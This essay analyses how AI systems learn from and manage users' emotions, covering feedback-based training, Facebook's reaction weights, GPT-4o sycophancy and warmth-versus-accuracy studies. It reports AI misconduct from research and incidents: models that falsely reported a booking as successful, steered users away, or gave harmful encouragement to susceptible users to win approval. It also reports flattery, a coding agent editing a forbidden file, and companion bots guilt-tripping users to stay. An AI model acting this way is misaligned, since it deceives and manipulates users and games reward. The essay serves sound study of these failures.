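Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labels altogether. Their method shows the model a user's next message and asks how likely the model would have been to write each part of its previous answer had it known what was coming. Each token, which is a word or part of a word, gets a score:

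score = ln [P(token | conversation, next message) / P(token | conversation)]

Suppose the assistant gave a 30% probability to the command that changed the payment settings, and would give it 3% after reading "I told you not to touch that file". The command's score is ln(0.03 / 0.30), or about −2.3, so training makes it less likely. If the probability of the code that repaired the test stays at 50%, its score is ln 1 = 0, so training doesn't penalize the repair.

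After training on 14,000 conversations, the model Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following explicit instructions and from 49.3 to 51.9 on a general test of answer quality. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on the general test but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding problems. So a model can learn from complaints without getting worse at following instructions. These results do not overturn the earlier ones on long questions, because the models, training data and tests were all different.

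The method also depends on how the model interprets the next message. If a furious reply leads it to predict a longer apology as well as an untouched file, training will teach it both behaviors.

### Polarity and content

An emotional reaction has a polarity, which is positive or negative, and content, which is the information it gives about its cause. "USELESS!!!" is negative and has almost no content. "I told you not to touch that file" is also negative, but it identifies the action, refers to an earlier instruction and implies what the assistant should have done.

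With enough data, a company can still learn something from polarity. It could find that forbidden edits anger users more often than permitted ones, for example, but only if it had recorded which edits were forbidden. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, had users' "Dislike" clicks, but reviewers had to go through the disliked sessions to find out that agents were ignoring constraints, getting stuck in loops and making changes nobody had asked for.

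Training only on whether reactions are positive or negative can also reward the wrong quality. An upvote, for example, does not show whether a reader liked a comment because it was funny or because it was true. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a reward model on votes from the discussion site Reddit and used it to train six language models. All six became slightly better at recognising humour, but truthfulness fell whether or not the models had trained on the Reddit conversations themselves.

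A system can learn what to change from the content of a single complaint, even if the user isn't emotional. Baumann and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to change a project's description file. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. Comparing the request with the commands reveals the mistake.

The content of a complaint can also mislead. A system that took the developer's demand to approve every change literally would learn to interrupt everyone, and users can be wrong about what caused a problem. A company should therefore check a complaint against the log before training on it. Polarity is more useful for choosing which sessions to examine and for checking whether complaints become rarer after a change.

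### What coding tools do with frustration

Anthropic uses its record of users' swearing in roughly this way. Tangermann reports in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, confirmed this and said the company displays the signal on a dashboard. A developer who examined the leaked code also found a fuller classification of mood that applied only to Anthropic's employees. When an employee seemed upset, the tool prompted them to share the session, which would let the company find out what had gone wrong.

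Factory's *Signals* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads thousands of sessions a day from Droid, Factory's coding agent, for signs of "friction" and "delight". Friction includes an escalating tone, repeated rephrasing and undone work. The system summarises each problem without quoting the user. When a problem becomes common enough, the system opens a repair task, Droid writes a fix, and a person approves it. Factory reports that this process resolves 73% of such issues automatically, in under four hours on average.

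This use of frustration is safer than training directly on it, because a person can see what the system proposes to change. Factory also reports that repeated rephrasing fell by 30% within two days of a change to how Droid handles ambiguous requests. But the system analyses only sessions of at least 30 agent steps, so it would miss a developer who gave up after the first forbidden edit.

Factory's measure of delight has a different problem. Sessions in which Droid made a mistake and recovered well scored higher than sessions with no mistakes. Factory concludes that users value resilience over perfection. The result may also reflect prediction error, because a mistake lowers a user's expectations and a recovery then exceeds them. The developer might be delighted to get her payment settings back, but would probably have preferred that the assistant had never touched them.

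## Evidence and target: what happens when a system is rewarded for how people feel

If Factory rewarded its coding agent for the delight users show when it recovers from a mistake, training could teach it to break things and then repair them. Measuring delight without rewarding it is less risky, and may help the company learn what users want.

The difference is between two kinds of system. A target system maximises expressed satisfaction. An evidence system maximises what the person wants and uses expressed satisfaction as data about it:

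Target system: choose the action with the highest expected satisfaction

Evidence system: choose the action with the highest expected value to the person, where P(wants | satisfaction, action) ∝ P(satisfaction | wants, action) × P(wants)

The evidence system's formula includes the action because the same happy reply can mean different things depending on what the system did to get it.

### Flattery

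Suppose the assistant has repaired the developer's login test with a new approach, and there is an even chance that she wants it to use the same approach in the rest of the project. It can report the repair plainly, or it can first tell her that her code is brilliant. All the numbers are invented:

| Report | Happy reply if she wants the approach | Happy reply if she does not | Happy replies overall | Probability that she wants it, after a happy reply |
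|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Flattering | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The target system flatters her because 95% is more than 50%. The evidence system discounts the happy reply that flattery causes, because she would have been equally likely to send it no matter what she wanted.

The evidence system also has a reason not to flatter her. Suppose using the approach everywhere is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and dropping it is worth 0. After a plain report, the system keeps the approach if she replies happily and drops it otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 3 on average. After a flattering report, it can only guess whether she wants the approach, which is worth 0 on average. The system can still praise her, for example if she has said that encouragement helps her work, but it needs a reason other than the pleasure the praise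 gives her.

The main objection is that the evidence system has to learn from data how satisfaction relates to what users want, and what it learns may be wrong in these cases. If its data contains mostly plain reports, it may apply the 80% and 20% figures to flattering ones too. It would then keep the approach for 95% of the users it flatters, although half of them don't want it. It may also learn that flattering reports get more happy replies and treat this as evidence that users want flattery, which would make it behave like the target system.

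Choosing among many actions makes this worse. If the system's model of emotion is right about 999 possible replies and greatly overrates one, the system will tend to choose that one.

The objection shows that treating satisfaction as evidence isn't enough to prevent flattery. But an evidence system can be corrected by further evidence. The company could have the assistant flatter a random half of its users and count how many happy users in each half remove the new approach within a week. If 50% of the happy users in the flattered half do so, compared with 20% in the other half, the evidence system will stop treating happy replies to flattery as reliable evidence. A target system given the same figures would go on flattering, because flattery still produces the happy replies it is rewarded for.

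This check works only if flattery doesn't also affect what users do a week later. If the praise convinces the developer that a bad approach is good, she will keep it, and her choice will seem to confirm that she wanted it. The objection is therefore strongest when a system changes people's beliefs for a long time.

A company can build a target system without intending to. It may collect ratings as evidence about what users want, but once it trains the assistant to maximise a reward model's score, approval becomes the target. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of optimisation gives a system an incentive to influence whoever or whatever supplies its reward.

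### Training on a simulated user's emotions

Researchers have trained systems directly on emotional outcomes, mostly with simulated users. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps people find and book things. At each turn, the system writes several replies to the same message. A simulated user reacts to each one, and the reaction scores +1 if the emotion is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. A reply's "emotion advantage" is its score minus the average score for all the replies, divided by the standard deviation of those scores.

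Suppose a user is furious, and four replies score −1, −1, −1 and 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.7 for the reply that brought the user to neutral and about −0.6 for each of the others. This partly corrects for a user's terrible day, because a bad mood that lowers every score equally cancels out. But the method can't distinguish a reply that solved the problem from one that only soothed the user.

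Feng and colleagues compared several versions of the system over 3,000 simulated conversations each:

| Training | Tasks completed | Average sentiment (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion training | 54.4% | 0.327 |
| Reward for emotion | 49.0% | 0.404 |
| Reward for completing the task | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| Both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 |

Rewarding emotion alone made the simulated users happiest but the system worst at completing its tasks. The system also left out or invented details more often, and Feng and colleagues suggest that such replies can still please the simulated user. In a second, weaker model, however, the emotion reward alone raised task completion from 47.2% to 49.8%. In both models, the two rewards together gave the highest task completion.

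Real people also tried the system. Those who used the version with both rewards rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the version with no emotion training. 91% said it had given them everything they needed, compared with 88%. The second version also had no reward for completing tasks, so these results do not show that the emotion reward helped. The people wrote much shorter messages than the simulated users.

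In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give emotional support. A language model simulates the user, with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator infers how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score is the reward.

Training with a reward for emotion raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model kept most of its other abilities. Its score went from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test and from 26.7 to 28.0 on a coding test.

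Part of the gain is in pleasing one particular simulated user. By default, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing. When Wang and colleagues tested the trained model with a more reserved, harder-to-please version of the user, its score fell to 59.6. That is still much higher than the original 13.3, but the two scores come from different tests.

The model also learned to praise and empathise much more, but it still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. That may be right for someone who wants to be heard, but the developer wants her payment settings back. A model trained with these simulated users might tell her how frustrating it must be to lose control of her own work.

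Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores "verifiable" because each change follows from recorded reasoning about the user's character and goals. They also cite evidence that the scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire. But the users are simulated, and their feelings follow from wants that the designers wrote down, so the scores can't show how often real people's feelings follow from their wants. Nobody can ask a simulated user the next day whether the conversation helped, and the simulated user can't find out later that the assistant lied unless the designers simulate that too.

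### Anger counted as interest

In *Reactions Now Available Globally*, Krug (2016), a product manager at Facebook, presented five new emoji reactions for expressing how a post makes someone feel: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". According to DW, Facebook said it would at first treat any of them like a "like", as a sign that the person wanted to see more of that kind of content.

This rule was reasonable for some posts. Fortune (2015) reports that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited a post about a death in the family to explain why Facebook needed new reactions. A friend who clicks "sad" on that post probably wants to hear such news. But someone who clicks "angry" on a false story about vaccines may want fewer stories like it.

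In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes when it ranked posts, according to leaked documents described in Merrill and Oremus's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). Under this rule, a post with 50 likes and 60 angry reactions would earn 350 points, more than a post with 300 likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the headline singles out anger when the extra weight applied to all five reactions. The formula therefore rewarded strong emotion, whether positive or negative.

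Facebook also had reasons for the weight other than estimating what people wanted to see. Merrill and Oremus report that the company often gave new features high weights to get people to use them, and that posts with many emoji reactions tended to keep users engaged. Facebook's target was engagement, and it counted the angry reaction because that reaction helped predict engagement.

Zuckerberg once told a user who wanted a "dislike" button, "You can use the angry face." According to a news report carried by Canal Meio, a Facebook researcher pointed out in December 2019 that the angry face then counted four times as much as a like towards showing people more of the same. People who followed Zuckerberg's advice were therefore prompting Facebook to show them more of what they disliked.

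Anger was the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 63 billion likes. Even with each one counted as five likes, angry reactions would have added only about 3% to the weight of the likes. They did harm because of the posts that drew them, which Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

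Facebook cut the weight of each emoji reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and according to one document, users' activity on the site did not change. Facebook changed other weights in the same overhaul, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain the whole improvement. But the unchanged activity suggests the company had gained little from rewarding anger.

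Giving anger a weight of zero means ignoring it as evidence of what people want to see. This is safer than counting it as interest, but it also discards information. A negative weight would have been a mistake too, because reports of corruption can anger people who are glad to have read them. One employee similarly said that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. To interpret an angry click, Facebook would have needed to know whether the person was angry at the post or at what it described.

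A system can still reward anger after the angry reaction is removed from its formula. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Facebook's data scientists also blamed the heavy weight on reshared posts for making angry voices louder. Rewarding any kind of engagement can have this effect if angry posts get more of it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether users want the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selects. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each user followed. Without being told which list a tweet came from, the users rated each one for the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

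The table shows how the tweets chosen by the ranking differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Users' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking chose angrier tweets, and users wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that this kind of ranking made people spend more time on the site, so an economist who looked only at behaviour would conclude that people preferred it. Overall, users said they wanted its tweets slightly more. Engagement is therefore some evidence of what people want, but it was misleading where the ranking amplified anger most.

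Milli and colleagues then sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than those chosen for engagement. But most of the difference came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want avoids counting their anger as interest, but some people want to read attacks on their opponents.

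The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and a real ranking system can choose from far more than 20 tweets. With a larger pool, people might have picked more civil tweets from the other side. In one variation, when a user wanted two tweets equally, Milli and colleagues favoured the one without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side.

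### Pleasure counted as benefit

Facebook misread what the angry reaction meant. Even when a company correctly judges that users are pleased, it can wrongly assume that what pleased them is good for them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

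The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not say how much the ratings contributed.

Adding a reward for user ratings can make a system favour flattery even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer wins by 1.30 to 1.15. If they count twice as much, the flattering answer wins by 2.5 to 2.2. Even if the main reward penalises flattery, a large enough reward for pleasing people will outweigh the penalty.

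OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was a weak check because the test, like the training, relied on ratings, along with users' choices between answers and how much they used the model. If flattery raises ratings in training, it will probably raise them in the test too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

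The company later called this the wrong decision and wrote that it was "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". An evidence system would also have to interpret feedback correctly. The testers' doubts were a reason to give users' approval of this version less weight than usual, much as a rise in happy replies is weaker evidence once the assistant has started flattering people.

### Feelings the system has changed

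In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a system created the satisfaction it was supposed to learn from. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

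The users in this case were sincerely pleased because they believed they had tickets. But they would have been just as pleased if the claim were false, so their pleasure was not evidence that the model had booked anything. The developer was in the same position when the assistant reported success without mentioning the payment settings. If she had thanked it then, a company that trained on her thanks would have rewarded a misleading report.

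In another setting, users describe temptations such as drug use or violence to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Williams and colleagues divided the users into those who would approve of harmful encouragement and those who would not. Even when only 2% were in the first group, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

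Averages can hide this. If approval among that 2% rises from 20% to 90% and nobody else's changes, overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, which a company would see as a small improvement. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with such users making up 2% of the total scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

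All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected harm to emerge. The experiments therefore don't show how often real users would reward such behaviour, or whether a company's full set of safeguards would stop it. But they show that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of easily influenced users, even when no one tells it to look for them. The effect also appeared in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

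### Later ratings and richer rewards

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced a remedy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. One way to do this is to ask people for a rating days or weeks after a conversation. How much that helps depends on the error:

| Error | Example | What a later rating could show |
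|---|---|---|
| Anger counted as interest | Facebook's angry reaction | Little, unless the company also asks whether people want more such posts |
| Pleasure counted as benefit | A chatbot that urges a user to act on impulse | Regret, if the user has seen the consequences and blames the advice |
| Feelings the system changed counted as evidence about it | A false report that a booking succeeded | Anger, once the user finds out |

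The booking experiment shows when delaying the rating stops helping. A user who believes he has a ticket will learn the truth at the airport, so a later rating would reflect the lie. But if the model has persuaded him not to travel, he may never learn that the booking tool failed. He might even be grateful for the advice about the weather. To catch this, the company has to compare what the model said with the record of the failed booking.

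Later ratings have other drawbacks. Many people won't answer, and those who stopped using the assistant because of its bad advice may be the least likely to. Those who do answer may not remember which reply they are rating. A company could still use a small number of later ratings to check in which kinds of conversation immediate reactions predict them well, and then trust immediate reactions only in those.

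A system can also try to predict later consequences during training. In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model that, before choosing how to reply, identifies the facts of the situation, the user's needs and the user's appraisal of what happened. The model then predicts how its reply will change the user's needs, appraisals and emotions, and another model judges whether the prediction is plausible. The reward also covers factual reliability and the predicted course of the user's emotions over the whole conversation.

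Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that comes from looking only a few steps ahead. If each step counts half as much as the one before, every additional step of lookahead halves the largest possible error. The proof assumes the system knows what will happen in those steps, but in practice it has to predict them, and its mistakes accumulate. Zhang and colleagues therefore look only a short way ahead.

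EmoLLM produced better emotional outcomes than earlier methods, including RLVER, in most comparisons, and its answers remained factually reliable. Its reward for factual reliability should discourage a lie about a booking, which a reward for emotion alone would not. But simulated users and model judges still supply the rewards, so the system depends on their predictions of how people react. If they predict that the developer will feel better after a warm apology, the model will learn to apologise warmly, whether or not she wants that.

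## Management: calming, comforting and steering the user

An assistant manages a user's emotion when it acts to change the feeling rather than to address what the feeling is about, as when it apologises at length to soothe an angry developer. One act can do both, since restoring her payment settings will probably also calm her down. A rough test for management is whether the assistant would still have a reason to act if the act had no effect on how she felt. It would have good reason to restore her settings even if she stayed furious, but praising her patience would be pointless if it left her mood unchanged.

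Some management is harmless or kind. A nurse may ask a child about his dog to distract him from an injection, and nobody expects her to debate vaccines with him instead. But if an adult asked about side effects and she distracted him instead of answering, he could fairly object.

### Reasoning with someone and handling them

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* explains what the adult would be objecting to. People who deal with each other as participants in a relationship care about each other's intentions. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts as much by accident as out of contempt, but the contempt causes a resentment that an accident doesn't. Someone who takes the "objective attitude" steps out of this relationship and sees the other person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, so a gentle reply can still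 express it. But someone whose attitude is wholly objective can only pretend to reason with the other person.

Strawson also separates two kinds of plea that soften resentment. "He didn't know" excuses one act, and others can still reason with the person. "He wasn't himself" and "he's only a child" invite others to stop treating him as a full participant, at least for a while. An assistant faces the same choice when a developer sends it an angry message. If it thinks she has misread the log, it can show her the log, but if it concludes that she is merely stressed, it has no reason to show her anything.

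People sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults too, for instance as a refuge from "the strains of involvement" or as an aid to policy. Strawson thinks that, being human, they can't keep this up for long. But a company can have software handle every angry customer this way for years.

The distinction between managing the developer and reasoning with her can apply to what the assistant does, even if the model is incapable of resentment or gratitude. One could object that such a model can only pretend to reason with her, so everything it writes to her is management. But when she points out that she had put the file off limits, and the assistant checks the log and restores the file, her reason has changed the outcome in a way that her tone alone did not. This is less than Strawson meant by a relationship, but it is enough to tell a good reply from a bad one. The people who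 run the company can also take her complaint seriously in Strawson's full sense.

### A panic, a double charge and a death

Someone in a panic may need calming before they can take in an answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply acknowledges his fear and tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then suggests that he breathe slowly and name things he can see and touch, recommends people he could talk to, and asks what frightens him most. The breathing exercise is management, but the reply also answers his claim directly and invites him to say more. Strawson allows for such mixtures, since he says the objective and participant attitudes do not altogether exclude each other. The sample reply is very long for someone in a panic, though,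 and a shorter one might work better.

If the danger is real, the assistant should address it before trying to calm the user. If a user writes in terror that her kitchen is filling with smoke, the assistant should tell her to get out and call the fire brigade. A developer who has just started deleting the wrong database needs the command that stops it. Calming either user first would waste time, and a clear instruction may calm them anyway.

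Suppose a phone company has charged a customer twice. He complains angrily to its assistant, which apologises, says that his frustration makes complete sense and offers a small voucher. He thanks it and leaves, and the second charge stays on his account. He would rate the conversation well, but the assistant has failed him, because his anger was about the charge. It has also made him less likely to get his money back, since he has stopped pressing for it.

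Grieving users often don't need the assistant to manage their emotions. Suppose a widow writes at night that the house is too quiet. She hasn't asked to be cheered up or given a solution, and the assistant has no solution to give. A list of ways to feel better would treat her grief as a problem to fix, whereas asking what her husband was like would respond to the person she is grieving. It would be good if that conversation comforted her, but it would be worth having even if she cried throughout.

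Her case becomes harder if she asks whether an earlier scan might have saved him. Telling her that nothing could have been done may be the kindest reply tonight, but it may also be false.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether a warmer manner makes models less truthful. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style. According to the first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate the user's feelings and keep every fact unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and asked them questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy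 theories and medicine.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The largest increase was 8.6 points, on the medical questions. The study's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average increase on any of the four tasks.

The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question, such as a remark about feeling down, and in some tests a wrong answer that the user believed. The gap between warm and original models changed as follows:

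| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison, where the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. In the study's example, a user who feels down about everything says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees with him.

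Ordinary side effects of training do not explain the result. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, brief and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', and they stayed below those of the warm models. The 2025 version ran this check on only two models, and the later version added GPT-4o. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

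The models learned to get facts wrong even though the answers they were trained on were meant to preserve the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they write warmly, so a model that learns warmth may also learn to soften the truth. Alternatively, human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training.

The experiment doesn't show that every warm assistant has this problem. All five models date from 2024, and companies may train warmth more carefully than the researchers did. Real users may also seldom mix sadness with a factual question. But the tests used questions with clear answers, and it is easier to flatter someone about matters without one, such as a quarrel.

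Evidence on newer assistants is less direct. In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. People often have strong feelings about these subjects, but the figures can't show that the feelings caused the sycophancy. Another possible explanation is that it is easier to defer to a user when nobody can check the answer.

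### Emotional wording on its own

If a sad message made any model less accurate, the cause would be how models read emotion rather than warmth. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before questions from six tests, ranging from school mathematics to social reasoning. The sentences expressed happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger, and some were rude.

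Most of the effects were tiny. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 94.97% of the mathematics problems with no emotional sentence, 94.77% after an angry one and 95.42% after a sad one. Stronger wording made little further difference on medical questions. Results varied more on the test of social reasoning, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's. This variation may be partly reasonable, because a speaker's feelings can be relevant to a question about people but not to a mathematics problem.

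The two studies are consistent with each other if a user's sadness worsens answers mainly in models that have learned to put warmth first. But the studies used different questions and models, and Zhao and colleagues tested single messages, so emotion might matter more in a long conversation.

Their results are also relevant to whether a company should tone down angry messages before its assistant reads them. In the mathematics test, paraphrasing the question reduced accuracy more than adding an emotional sentence did. With surprise, for example, DeepSeek's score fell to 88.36%. A system that rewrote the developer's message in calmer language could lose the detail she was complaining about.

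Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose which emotion to add to each question, and this improved results more reliably than using one emotion throughout. No single emotion helped consistently, so a user who shouts at a model probably won't get better answers to this kind of question.

Together, the studies support letting a user's sadness change how an assistant gives an answer, but not whether the answer is true. If an earlier scan might have found the tumour, the assistant shouldn't tell the widow that nothing could have been done. It can ask whether she wants to discuss this tonight, explain what her husband's doctors knew at the time, and leave out survival statistics she hasn't asked for. If the answer is uncertain, it can say so.

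A person's sadness can change the correct answer to a question about that person. If a widow asks whether she should sell her house this month, the answer depends partly on her grief, and "wait a while" may be better advice for her than for a cheerful owner of the same house.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as it doesn't mislead. It may also give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only in the way they return to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

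OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as the basis of the new version, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work they can rely on. Supporting human agency means helping people better understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that left the phone customer calm but uninformed would fall short on both values.

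The Spec also has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The developer's capitals seem to count as such context, which would make them evidence of what the developer wants as well as a sign of emotion to soothe.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The widow's question is difficult because care and honesty seem to lead to different replies, and a list of values doesn't show how to combine them.

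Anthropic's updated usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, bans sustained and needless cruelty towards Claude. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the ban exempts ordinary frustration and pushback, so the developer's insults are within the rules. Anthropic enforces the ban by letting Claude end a conversation, unless the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Strawson mentions that people sever a relationship when the strains of involvement become too great. The exemption matters because an assistant that has just broken an instruction could otherwise end the conversation to avoid answering for it.

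### Routing distressed users to another model

A company can also manage emotional conversations by changing which model replies. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company gave signs of acute distress as an example and said that its reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently.

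Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a wider test in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It decided separately for each message, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The Decoder pointed out that this went beyond acute distress, and that users would notice the switch only if they asked. A widow who wanted to talk about her husband could therefore get replies from a different model without knowing why the tone had changed.

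In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained some sign of suicidal thoughts. Because these messages are so rare, even a good detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. Out of a million messages, it will correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag about 10,000. About 22 of every 23 flagged messages will then be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

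That is the right choice if the response does little harm to people who didn't need it. A careful answer that asks one extra question meets this condition. Refusing to discuss anything but a crisis line does too much harm, because it would turn away thousands of people to protect hundreds, and might not help the hundreds either.

OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines across several kinds of mental health conversation. On a deliberately difficult set of more than 1,000 conversations involving problems such as delusions and mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. This is a large improvement by a standard that OpenAI developed with clinicians, but the clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of the replies they judged. The figures also measure only the model's replies, not how users fared afterwards.

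### Softer voices and longer goodbyes

Management can also change how an emotion sounds to someone else. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, has developed software that makes angry callers sound calmer to call-centre staff by altering their tone of voice but not their words. It is meant to protect staff, who may spend all day listening to callers shout at them.

This is easier to defend than the voucher because the agent still hears the caller's full complaint, such as that the company charged him twice. But the agent loses evidence of how much it matters to him, and a caller who relies on tone to show that he is desperate may lose a lot. The software could keep that evidence by showing the agent a note that the caller sounds upset, though the note would be only as reliable as the software's reading of voices.

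Some companion apps, which offer users a chatbot as a friend or partner, use emotion to keep people from leaving. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot answered the goodbye with a manipulative appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such appeals increased how much people engaged after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

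A company that measured only time spent would take this as a sign that users wanted to stay, much as Facebook once counted an angry click as interest. *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits OpenAI, in principle, to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

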